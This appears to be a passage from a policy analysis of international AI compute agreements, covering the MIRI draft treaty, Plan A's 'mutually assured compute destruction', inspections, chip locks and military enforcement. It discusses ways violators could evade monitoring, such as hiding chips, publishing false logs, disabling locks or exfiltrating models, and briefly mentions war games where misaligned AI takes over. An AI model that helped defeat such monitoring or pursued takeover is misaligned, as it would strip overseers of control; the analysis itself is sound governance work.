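A small presence could still work as a tripwire if expelling it triggered a step that the parties had agreed on in advance, with no further vote. Schelling gives two examples of governments that tried to give up their own discretion over such a decision. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise if the country was attacked, even without orders, and to treat any government order to stop as false. In April 1940 Switzerland told every soldier that it would fight if invaded, and that any message to the contrary was enemy propaganda. Schelling thought arrangements like these could make a threat more believable, but warned that they could also be quite dangerous.

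In a compute agreement, the automatic step would have to take effect within the warning time. An immediate halt to chip deliveries is simple, and each exporting country could write it into its own law, but it doesn't affect chips the host already has. Releasing the other parties from their limits punishes the violator without stopping the run. The best fit is a system in which the chips need regular permission to keep working and the inspectors renew it. If each permission lasts 24 hours, a host that expels the inspectors at the start of a 69-hour run can finish only about a third of it. If the host is already 90% done, permission would have to lapse in less than seven hours to stop the run. This assumes that the host can't defeat the locks on the chips. The technology for such locks is not yet ready.

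With such a rule, the number of inspectors hardly matters. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about five people, and they could be enough, with a few more for the equipment. The inspectors' nationality may matter more. The Berlin garrison was American, British and French, so an attack on it would have involved all three governments directly. An inspector who works for an international organisation commits no particular government to respond, so a team meant as a tripwire should include citizens of the states whose response the host fears most.

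The automatic response also has to be one that all parties can tolerate when it is triggered by mistake. If 300 sites each have a 1% chance per year of losing contact with their inspectors for an innocent reason, such as a flood or a cut cable, there is a 95% chance of at least one false alarm each year. If the response is to idle a data center for a day, the parties can pay compensation and carry on. If the response is to destroy the chips, as in the proposal called Plan A, or to launch an air strike, the parties would want somebody to check first. Checking takes time and restores some of the discretion that the automatic rule was supposed to remove.

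## An agreement with inspectors at every large AI site: the MIRI draft

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of a draft compute agreement. The agreement would put all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, with inspectors on site at first. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to do so safely. That might take decades. People could keep using existing AI models in the meantime.

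MIRI calls its numbers best guesses and accepts that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement. It thinks the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time.

### What developers could still train

The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times that much. The limit is low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because a low limit leaves a margin in case algorithms improve. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. Many of these are public and governments can't recall them, but the draft would forbid anyone from training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

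Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then both approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods from an approved list, and monitors can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

Each of the two governments could therefore veto any medium-sized training run in the other's country. The number of inspectors needed depends on how many developers apply. A run at the lower limit, 10²² FLOP, takes 16 H100s about a week, which costs less than $6,000 if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A university laboratory might therefore need inspectors from two governments for a fairly ordinary experiment.

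### Gathering the chips

The draft covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely cross that threshold by accident. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

Each member has 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory, gather them into declared facilities, and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners keep their property. A large data center can stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster would usually have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely. This adds work in the first months but leaves inspectors with fewer buildings to watch in later years.

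Broken chips count as working until monitors have certified their destruction. This rule would avoid the problem Iraq created in 1991 by destroying weapons without witnesses.

An appendix to the draft sets out a timetable by cluster size. Its run times, given below, assume low-precision arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which makes a run about 2.5 times as fast as in the earlier calculations.

| Cluster size, H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
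|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline for authorities to register a cluster falls at about the time a forbidden run started on the first day would finish. But the largest clusters could finish such a run within hours. Under the appendix, personnel would therefore be at the major data centers on the first day, and governments would be expected to have been tracking every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement begins. The urgent early work covers few sites, and the slower search for small clusters can follow.

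The timetable runs past the 120 days that the article it implements allows for clusters of every size. The longer timetable is probably more realistic. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They also acknowledge that working in phases gives a state more time to hide chips.

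### Inspectors now, better chips later

Once the chips are in declared facilities, members must accept "continuous on-site verification" of how the chips are used. The draft lists much the same methods as Koopmanschap and Barten, including cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared work, but doesn't specify which combination to use.

People would have to do much of the monitoring in person at first, because current chips have security weaknesses that would let their owners get around remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues therefore give inspectors ongoing physical access. The draft doesn't state how many inspectors a site needs, but it cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of placing two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Those inspectors work in their own country, at plants whose owners are not trying to deceive a rival government.

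Connecting chips with slow cables is a simple measure that could reduce the work of inspection. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent large training runs while still allowing everyday use. This was true of the methods used in 2025 but may not remain so.

The authors hope that secure monitoring devices on the chips will later replace many of the inspectors. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop these devices, and think fitting them to existing chips could take another one to two years. On that schedule, the inspectorate would need its full staff for three to seven years.

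If the monitors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by one of the four authors, treats this as a last resort because it ends the income from the chips. Verifying a shutdown would probably need the least skilled staff, though, since checking that a server has no power is easier than checking what it is computing.

Military and intelligence data centers could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the agreement easier to accept, but it would also lighten inspection at the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

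### Factories and researchers

Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and production would stop wherever they couldn't. MIRI suggests that inspectors install cameras and count the parts at each stage, making sure workers dispose of the defective ones. Probably only two or three plants have the type of production line that makes most AI chips, so this part of the inspectorate could be small.

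The draft restricts research as well, because better algorithms can make up for missing chips. It estimates that past progress has cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. No inspectorate could keep up for long if the limit of 16 chips had to shrink at these rates. It would reach a single chip in two and a half years at the lower rate and in eight months at the higher rate.

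Chip controls alone would not stop this research. MIRI cites early work that found about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. The draft therefore adds interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some companies. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so following the most important people looks manageable. MIRI admits that it has not settled how to define the forbidden research or how to verify that it has stopped.

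The MIRI draft assumes that humans do the research, because it judged that the AI systems of August 2025 could not do enough of it to matter. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so an agreement signed today would probably require monitoring what existing models are used for. The draft expects this to be much harder than detecting training.

### Who decides, and who can refuse

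An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, who may add others, and it acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council keeps the registers, coordinates the monitoring and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of this body can immediately tighten a limit for up to 30 days, but either council member can veto the change. The United States and China also run their own verification efforts and receive everything the technical body learns.

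A member that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. If the council agrees, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Twenty inspections would be few without good leads. If there were 1,000 suspicious buildings and one of them hid a cluster, 20 random inspections would have a 2% chance of including that building. Speed also matters, because at the speeds assumed in the draft, a cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 28 hours. A day's delay would use up most of that time.

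The voting rule is a more serious weakness. Because the council needs consensus, China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-country council that approved challenge inspections by majority vote. The consensus rule is probably easier for the two governments to accept, but it removes the formal right to inspect a suspicious site in the two countries where that right matters most. Refusing an inspection would still be informative, as expelling inspectors would be, and each side would still have its own intelligence services.

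### From consultation to force

The draft sets out what members can do about a suspected violation, roughly in this order.

1. Consultation. A member raises its concern with the suspect, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the member can take the matter to the council.
2. Penalties. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
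3. Economic isolation. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. Countries outside the agreement are already unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them.
4. "Protective actions". Members can sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize chips, or use military force to disable or destroy the hardware.

A member can take the fourth step on its own, without the council's prior approval, if it has credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. In an emergency, it can skip the earlier steps. The action must be necessary and proportionate, with as little harm to civilians as practical. The member must publicly announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or change a government. The council reviews the action afterwards, and other members promise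 not to retaliate.

Each country would use whatever forces it already has. The technical body has no troops, and the draft creates no standing force, assigns no units and doesn't require members to keep anything ready. It sets many deadlines for declarations and replies, but none for halting a run once it is found. The draft also gives no number of inspectors, no budget and no size for any military force, so a government would have to work out for itself how much capacity to have in place on the first day.

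The threat of force is reasonably convincing against a small country, especially if Washington and Beijing agree. Between the United States and China, the threat depends on each nuclear power's promise to treat an attack on its data centers as legitimate and not retaliate. Scher and colleagues think leaders who understood the danger would accept this, and they put the threat in the draft because they believe stating it deters better than implying it. But if a government were already breaking the agreement, the others would have little reason to trust its promise not to retaliate.

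The commentary on withdrawal mentions gentler ways to stop a violator. Each government could have a switch that permanently shuts off the other's chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also place important data centers in third countries, where others could seize them. The authors left these out to keep deterrence to a minimum. They list remote shutdown by the council as a possible monitoring method, but under the consensus rule, the violator would have to agree to its own shutdown.

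Leaving the agreement takes 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its chip-making equipment, and afterwards it remains subject to protective actions. This is much stricter than the INF Treaty, which required only six months' notice and a statement of reasons. But the rule depends on cooperation from a government that has decided to leave.

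### Why the authors want to start at full strength

The main reason for heavy inspection from the start is that preventing a dangerous model from being trained takes far less inspection than containing it afterwards, which is very hard. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters, and nobody could prove to a rival that every copy was gone.

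Scher and colleagues add that delay makes the inspectors' job bigger, because chips spread to more places and governments that come to see superintelligence as strategically important may start building secret sites. The researchers reject the cheaper option of monitoring only new chips, because a violator needs a certain number of unmonitored chips, not a certain share of the world's supply. They also think voluntary registration wouldn't work, since each side would assume the other was holding some chips back.

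These arguments support having the search and the monitoring ready early, but they don't show that governments must agree to everything at once. An appendix describes a gradual political path in which the United States and China first exchange information, then announce large training runs to each other, then test verification methods together, and only after that adopt the full limits. Inspectors could practise during the earlier stages, but AI development would continue.

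### Countries that stay outside

A common objection is that careful countries would stop while others raced ahead. The MIRI draft treats this as a serious concern. It estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

MIRI replies that outsiders would lack the necessary chips. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, almost nobody else could make competitive chips, and those that outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would offer newcomers access to supervised computing and help with costs. They would ban imports of AI services from countries that refused to join, and bar their own citizens from assisting prohibited research anywhere. If all that failed, members would take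 protective actions.

MIRI's reply is strong on chips but weaker on enforcement. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that pursue forbidden technology. But MIRI admits in its commentary on the draft that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and it believes that even one superintelligence would be too many. MIRI also concedes that watching outsiders would be expensive, especially early on, when few members share the cost, and that a few experts who moved abroad could greatly help a foreign project.

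MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance against a common enemy. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought together against Nazi Germany despite their hostility, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Such alliances aim to defeat a threat, not just deter it, and their members accept enormous costs. At its peak, American spending on the Second World War exceeded 40% of GDP. MIRI expects stopping superintelligence to cost much less, but gives no figure.

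The comparison helps explain why rivals might join, provided they agree on the danger. MIRI accepts that this threat is less clear than an invading army and does not come from outside in the same way. Any member of a compute agreement could itself build the AI they all fear, so members would need to inspect one another in a way that Britain and the Soviet Union did not when they fought Germany.

### Chips that members hide

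Even with good verification, some chips would go unmonitored. A researcher at MIRI guesses that there would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and hopes that this would be too few to matter. At the chip speeds used in the draft, 10,000 could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours and 500,000 in about half an hour, if the chips could all work together efficiently.

This is less serious than it sounds, because MIRI deliberately set the limit below the level it considers dangerous. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 hidden chips would need almost four months to train it, which leaves time to find them. But 500,000 chips would need little more than two days. Whether the margin is large enough depends on where in that range the number of hidden chips falls, and on whether the research ban holds.

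MIRI's answer to the remaining doubt is that leaders who feared extinction would spend billions of dollars on better verification and demand more intrusive access, implicitly threatening to destroy the infrastructure of anyone who refused. The researcher calls this "verification at gunpoint". Iraq let inspectors back in under similar pressure, but neither the United States nor China can put the other in Iraq's position.

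A violator might also try to spread one training run over many small sites, each below the size that owners must register. The original draft forbade this but made it hard to detect. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) uses a simulation based on published experiments to test a tighter registration rule, which counts a cluster's memory as well as its processing speed. In the simulation, the tighter rule would nearly double the violator's costs and force it to use five times as many sites.

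More sites mean more purchases, more technicians and more chances for someone to talk. Suppose each site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure, independent of the others. Investigators would then have a 33% chance of discovering at least one of 4,000 sites, and an 86% chance with 20,000 sites. The figures are invented, but they show how a registration rule can partly substitute for extra inspectors. MIRI thinks discovery would be very likely, because the authorities would already have gathered most existing chips, the agreement protects whistleblowers, and an inspection of one site might lead to the others.

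The simulation extrapolates to sizes that nobody has tried, so the exact factors are uncertain. Barnett writes only that a memory limit "might be sufficient". If it isn't, members could lower the size limit further, but they would have to search more and intrude more on ordinary businesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to improve, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

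### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, hurt the industry and financial markets, and end the United States' lead. Inspectors might learn secrets, and a government could abuse its new powers to monitor computing and track researchers. But Scher and colleagues think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more.

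The MIRI draft also accepts a military risk to keep existing AI services running. As long as the chips exist, a country that abandons the agreement can start a forbidden training run at once. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, and other countries would have far longer to respond. The authors chose to keep the chips because they expect monitoring and enforcement to work. The agreement therefore needs more inspectors and a faster response than one that removed the hardware.

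### Lighter drafts

Drafts with higher limits need less inspection on site because they leave more time to notice a forbidden run. *A Narrow Path* gives inspectors about eight years at a site that respects its cap on computing power. Occasional visits would be enough there, and the search for hidden sites could concentrate on buildings that satellites can find. Inspection can be lighter because the draft allows runs up to a thousand times larger than MIRI would, so the tradeoff is worthwhile only if those runs are safe. The treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) requires strict oversight above a compute threshold instead of a general halt. According to a forum post, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, this oversight would include audits of models and of information security, so it would need expert auditors at the companies that build the largest models more than guards at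 data centers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* leaves the enforcing agency, including its size, to later negotiations. A proposal that eva b posted on the forum LessWrong would have middle powers use trade restrictions to push other countries, including the superpowers, into a verification system like MIRI's. That coalition could begin with customs officials and few inspectors, but it would need the full inspectorate if it succeeded.

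## An agreement with destruction built in: Plan A

The MIRI draft would let a member bomb a violator's data center, but it doesn't require anyone to have the means ready. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026, would put the means in place at the start. The United States and China would each build their new data centers where the other could easily destroy them, and fill them with chips that stop working unless the other country keeps sending permission. Plan A calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

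AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story. The two governments make a deal in 2029, shortly before AI systems could take over AI research, and hold off superintelligence until 2040. The six authors recommend this course but don't predict it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, they put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

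### Why the plan needs a way back

The MIRI draft would stop large training runs, while Plan A would let AI keep improving, more slowly and in public view, until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s. Plan A would forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and each advance speeds up the next.

Meanwhile, both countries would go on building data centers. If the deal then collapsed, they would have far more chips for the race than when they signed it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that is broadly sympathetic to the plan, works out how much this matters. In AI Futures Project's figures, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. That is the same as

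speed-up ≈ (growth in compute)^0.7

| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 × | 1 × | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 × | 25 × | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 × | 600 × | 15 hours |

These figures are extrapolations, and a bottleneck that the formula leaves out could make a real explosion much slower. But they explain why Plan A calls for the ability to undo the growth in compute. They also imply that destroying 90% of the chips would slow an explosion only fivefold. To make it take a full year again, the parties would have to destroy 99% of all compute in 2033 and 99.99% in 2040, which would require far more than a few successful air strikes.

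### Sabotage without an agreement

The idea has a predecessor that needs no treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI described mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* lists the means they had in mind, including espionage, cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and their power supply, and insiders who tamper with the models.

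IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will therefore use force to prevent it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues more specifically that a superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, which no nuclear power could accept. It also argues against a crash American project because the data centers would be easy to find and hit.

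Convincing the other side that anyone would dare to strike a data center is harder than finding and hitting the building. Kokotajlo points out that many American data centers are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and that Chinese missiles landing there could easily start a world war. An American government that expects China to hold back for fear of that war may continue its project. Cyberattacks carry less risk of war, but the operator can repair the systems and restart from a saved copy of the model, so the delay may last only days or weeks. An attacker outside the country also has to guess how close the project is to success.

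Plan A is meant to fix these weaknesses through an agreement. Open research would show each government what the other was doing. The data centers would be far from any capital, and the locks on the chips would work without a missile strike. In exchange, both governments would have to agree to become vulnerable, which is a lot to ask. MAIM requires no such agreement, so the world would probably fall back on it if Plan A failed.

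### How each side would hold the other's switch

Kokotajlo describes two mechanisms and would use both.

The technical one is a lock in each new chip. An American chip would need a regular coded message from China, and a Chinese chip would need one from the United States.

The other is location. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country's troops could seize the other's data centers. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their own chips first to keep them out of enemy hands, with less bloodshed than a strike on the owner's home territory would cause.

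A hidden flaw could defeat the lock, but nobody can fake the location of a warehouse-sized building. The plan uses both the lock and foreign sites, partly because Kokotajlo found that some people thought foreign sites were politically impossible and others distrusted any technical switch.

The host countries have had no say in this so far. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states with their own interests. Kokotajlo's answer is to pick other countries if these two refuse. A country like Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might want the money, a share in the data centers and the ability to see what happens inside them. But a host could destroy the data centers on its soil, so every new host is another government with that power. Investors may be wary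 too. In the forum discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant guessed that announcing the plan would cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as announcing the end of the advanced chip industry.

### What the two sides could see

The switch covers only chips that the parties know about. Kokotajlo thinks that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centers, which governments could declare. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says authorities could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would move its chips into licensed data centers and let the other's auditors in. Auditors at the chip factories would also check where new chips went.

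The equipment would be cheap. The interview summary estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives a similar estimate for devices that copy the traffic between chips, about 0.2–1.5% of a data center's total cost. For comparison, keeping Boyd's 30,000 soldiers around Iraq would have cost about $3 billion a year.

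Plan A depends on cheap monitoring technology that Alexander thinks would take one to two years to get ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, still judged it unready on 1 December in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification*. A Plan A signed this month would therefore rely on human inspectors at first, like the other agreements, and the built-in destruction would be added later.

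The 1.5% of chips that might stay hidden would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two hours. This is less alarming under Plan A, which has no such limit. The concern there is whether a secret project could overtake the public ones, and Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the giant public data centers to do it within months, and should be even more worried about having no deal.

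That is a good argument for having some deal, but it doesn't fully protect this one. The secret project would keep going while the public ones held back, and it could read their published research. A decade from 2029 is also uncomfortably close to the planned end of the wait in 2040. The switch would not work on hidden chips bought before the deal, because they have no foreign lock and are not in Mongolia. Somebody would still have to find the secret site and stop it by other means.

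### Whether anyone would notice in time

Forethought's worry about detection follows from the table. If an explosion takes two weeks and monitors need several days to confirm a violation, the explosion may be half over by the time they do. By 2040, it would be finished before they confirmed anything. The violator could also copy the model and its research out of the building just before losing the chips, then start the next race well ahead.

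Kokotajlo replies that AI companies would publish the logs of their research data centers in real time, so that rival companies, foreign governments and academics could all read them. He argued harder for this than for any other part of the plan. If auditors came only once a month, he says, a company could do as it liked between visits, and a clever company may persuade them during a visit that a dangerous experiment is harmless. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

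The group's war games offer a little evidence for his view. About ten of the roughly 100 games it has run began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and those went much better on average. But in roughly two games that ended badly, the countries had limited compute without being able to see what companies used it for. They made little progress on safety, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The outcomes of such games depend heavily on the players' own assumptions, so this is more an illustration than a test.

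Public logs should catch a company that openly does something reckless, but they are much less effective against a government that publishes false logs. Forethought expects reliable monitoring to be very difficult against an opponent who attacks the monitoring equipment, especially one with millions of expert-level AI systems to search for flaws. It proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to help find these flaws, but admits this is awkward because the people who strengthen the equipment have to look for the same flaws.

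Copying the model out might be easier to prevent. Alexander describes data centers with connections so slow that sending out a model would take decades, and guards who search everyone for portable drives. These measures are meant to keep AI systems in, but they would also hinder a thief, unless the guards work for the thief. But for a two-terabyte model to take 20 years to send, the connection could carry only about 3 kilobytes a second. That may be enough for a site that only does research, but a site that serves millions of customers needs vastly more.

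The chip locks would also need shorter permissions as explosions get faster. A 24-hour permission would expire well before the end of a 15-day explosion in 2033, but by 2040 the explosion would be over before the permission expired.

### Whether the sites would stay easy to destroy

A violator who planned ahead would prepare to defend its data centers. Forethought imagines it secretly disabling the chip locks, then disrupting the other side's military operations and flying in troops to hold the sites for a few days, which might be all the time it needed. Forethought suggests that the owner should have no military presence near its data centers or anywhere near the host country. For the American sites in Mongolia, that might mean rules about bases and aircraft across a large part of Asia, and someone would have to verify compliance with those rules too.

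The arrangement also works best with two parties. If Europe catches up, and some of its data centers are within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country can stop Europe alone. Each has to trust its main rival to destroy the data centers it can't reach itself. China and Europe could even break the deal together. Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who gets to destroy what, and thinks it's very plausible that the talks would fail as a result.

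Attacks might also come from outside the two signatories. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Under Plan A, if a third country or a terrorist group hit an American site in Mongolia and Washington blamed Beijing, Washington might stop sending permission to every Chinese chip.

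### Whether the injured side would go through with it

Forethought is most concerned that a government with a working switch would choose not to use it. The scheme's name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Under Plan A, that fear would instead stop a country from punishing a violator. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centers, the United States would destroy China's. If China did nothing, it would keep its data centers.

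A simple calculation shows when a government should act. Let C be what it loses when its own compute goes, L what it loses if the violation ends in disaster, q the chance of that disaster if it does nothing, and r the chance that destroying the data centers prevents it. Acting is worthwhile when

q > C / (r × L)

If the disaster would be ten times as bad as losing the compute, and destruction is sure to work, the government should act once it puts the chance of disaster above 10%. If the violator has an even chance of getting its model out first, the threshold rises to 20%. If the economy depends on AI so heavily that losing the compute is half as bad as the disaster, the threshold is 50% when destruction is sure to work, and the government should never act when destruction has an even chance of failing. The numbers are invented, but two changes would predictably raise the threshold. C, the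 harm from losing the compute, would grow with the AI economy, and r, the chance that destruction works, would shrink the longer ministers took to decide.

C could become very large. The plan also confines chip factories and robots to zones that the other side can destroy, because a violator that lost only its data centers might quickly build new ones. Forethought writes that these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy by the late 2030s. It notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied against American export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against destroying most of the economy to be orders of magnitude greater.

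Another reason for China to hesitate is that using the switch would leave it further behind the United States. Both countries would keep the chips they owned before the deal in storage, out of reach of the switch. In Forethought's account, China would have somewhat more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much once both had lost their newer chips. The United States might also have already copied its new model to a safe place.

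When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo, she raised a version of this argument, which she credited to Tom Davidson. Kokotajlo agreed that the losses would be huge and said they should be. He wants a government to be able to stop a project that terrifies it, but huge losses would keep it from destroying a rival's chips over a tariff. The more frightening a project is, the more likely others are to accept those losses to stop it, so the most frightening projects should not happen.

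When asked whether the other side might back down, Kokotajlo agreed that it might. In his scenario, a new American president favours AI, safety research has made real progress, and American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are not convinced, but they think it will probably be fine and are unwilling to ruin their economies over the remaining risk. The United States calls their bluff, and everyone hopes for the best. Kokotajlo still thinks this would be much better than the present course, because the world would have had several years to prepare and the rivals would have judged the danger to be modest.

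This answer makes a reasonable case that the deal is better than none, but it concedes a lot about enforcement. The switch would stop only what a rival government finds terrifying at that moment, and a government with much to lose has every reason to be less alarmed. Schelling's garrison in Berlin had a similar weakness, because its value also depended on what Washington would do after the first deaths.

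Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would restore the threat's credibility but make false alarms far more serious. A system that gave one false alarm a century, on average, would have about a 10% chance of giving at least one between 2029 and 2040. Few governments would accept that risk of losing most of their economy by mistake.

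### Disputes that fall short of disaster

Most disagreements would be about things that are worrying but not terrifying. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a review on an online forum, objects that the plan offers almost nothing for handling them. It cites the plan's example from 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job, which would be valuable but would undermine existing safety tests. Chinese regulators approve, American ones are alarmed, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. The reviewer argues that agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes, and that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without such a procedure.

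One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt any better design that someone proposed. He thought that openness and the switch would still improve on the present even if governments had to improvise in each case. The reviewer was not persuaded and thought leaders would hesitate to sign because they would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from a rival.

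The reviewer also thinks the alarm is too ambiguous. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other can see them, but an intelligence explosion has no such clear signal. Governments would depend on experts who often disagree, and if a rival's reasons for using the switch were unclear, they would start to suspect other motives. China might use it after calculating that its economy depends less on AI chips and would suffer less if both sides lost them. An unstable American president might use it on a whim. Forethought's figures suggest a different temptation for the United States, which would end up with ten times its rival's compute.

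Kokotajlo accepts that dangers will be ambiguous, and calls bad decisions by regulators his "number one concern". He thinks any plan to build superintelligence has this problem, and that anyone worried enough about such decisions should support a complete shutdown instead. Plan A would at least give regulators more time and information, and a rival company would have a strong incentive to explain why an experiment was dangerous. He expects the heavy losses from using the switch to discourage its use for unrelated purposes. That works only if both sides would lose about equally, and neither the reviewer nor Forethought expects them to.

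The chip locks could provide some of the missing responses short of destruction. If a government could withhold permission for a day and then restore it, it could pause a suspicious project while the two sides argued, without destroying anything. This threat would be much easier to believe, but also much easier to abuse in the trade disputes where Kokotajlo doesn't want the switch used. A treaty could limit the abuse by capping the number of pauses, much as the INF Treaty capped inspections, and by requiring compensation for any that proved unjustified.

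### Building less that would need destroying

Forethought would prefer to reverse what the deal slows down, with governments banning new data centers and chip factories and letting AI improve gradually through better software. If that deal collapsed, the race would resume with roughly the compute of 2030, so an intelligence explosion would take closer to a year than a day, though better software would shorten it somewhat. Governments could then tolerate slower detection and would have time to debate what to do. They could also change course later by building data centers, whereas they would be very reluctant to tear down data centers that already existed.

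Kokotajlo calls this "very reasonable" and says he would be very happy with it, but he gives three reasons to prefer the original. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of the old kind, and spare compute would let developers choose safer but less efficient designs. Forethought agrees that the last point matters a great deal.

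In the discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, one participant wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry, a step deliberately left out of the MIRI draft. A co-author of the plan thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but noted that 100,000 hidden chips would then matter far more, because nobody else would be moving forward. The participant replied that most hidden chips would wear out in about five years, with no way to replace them.

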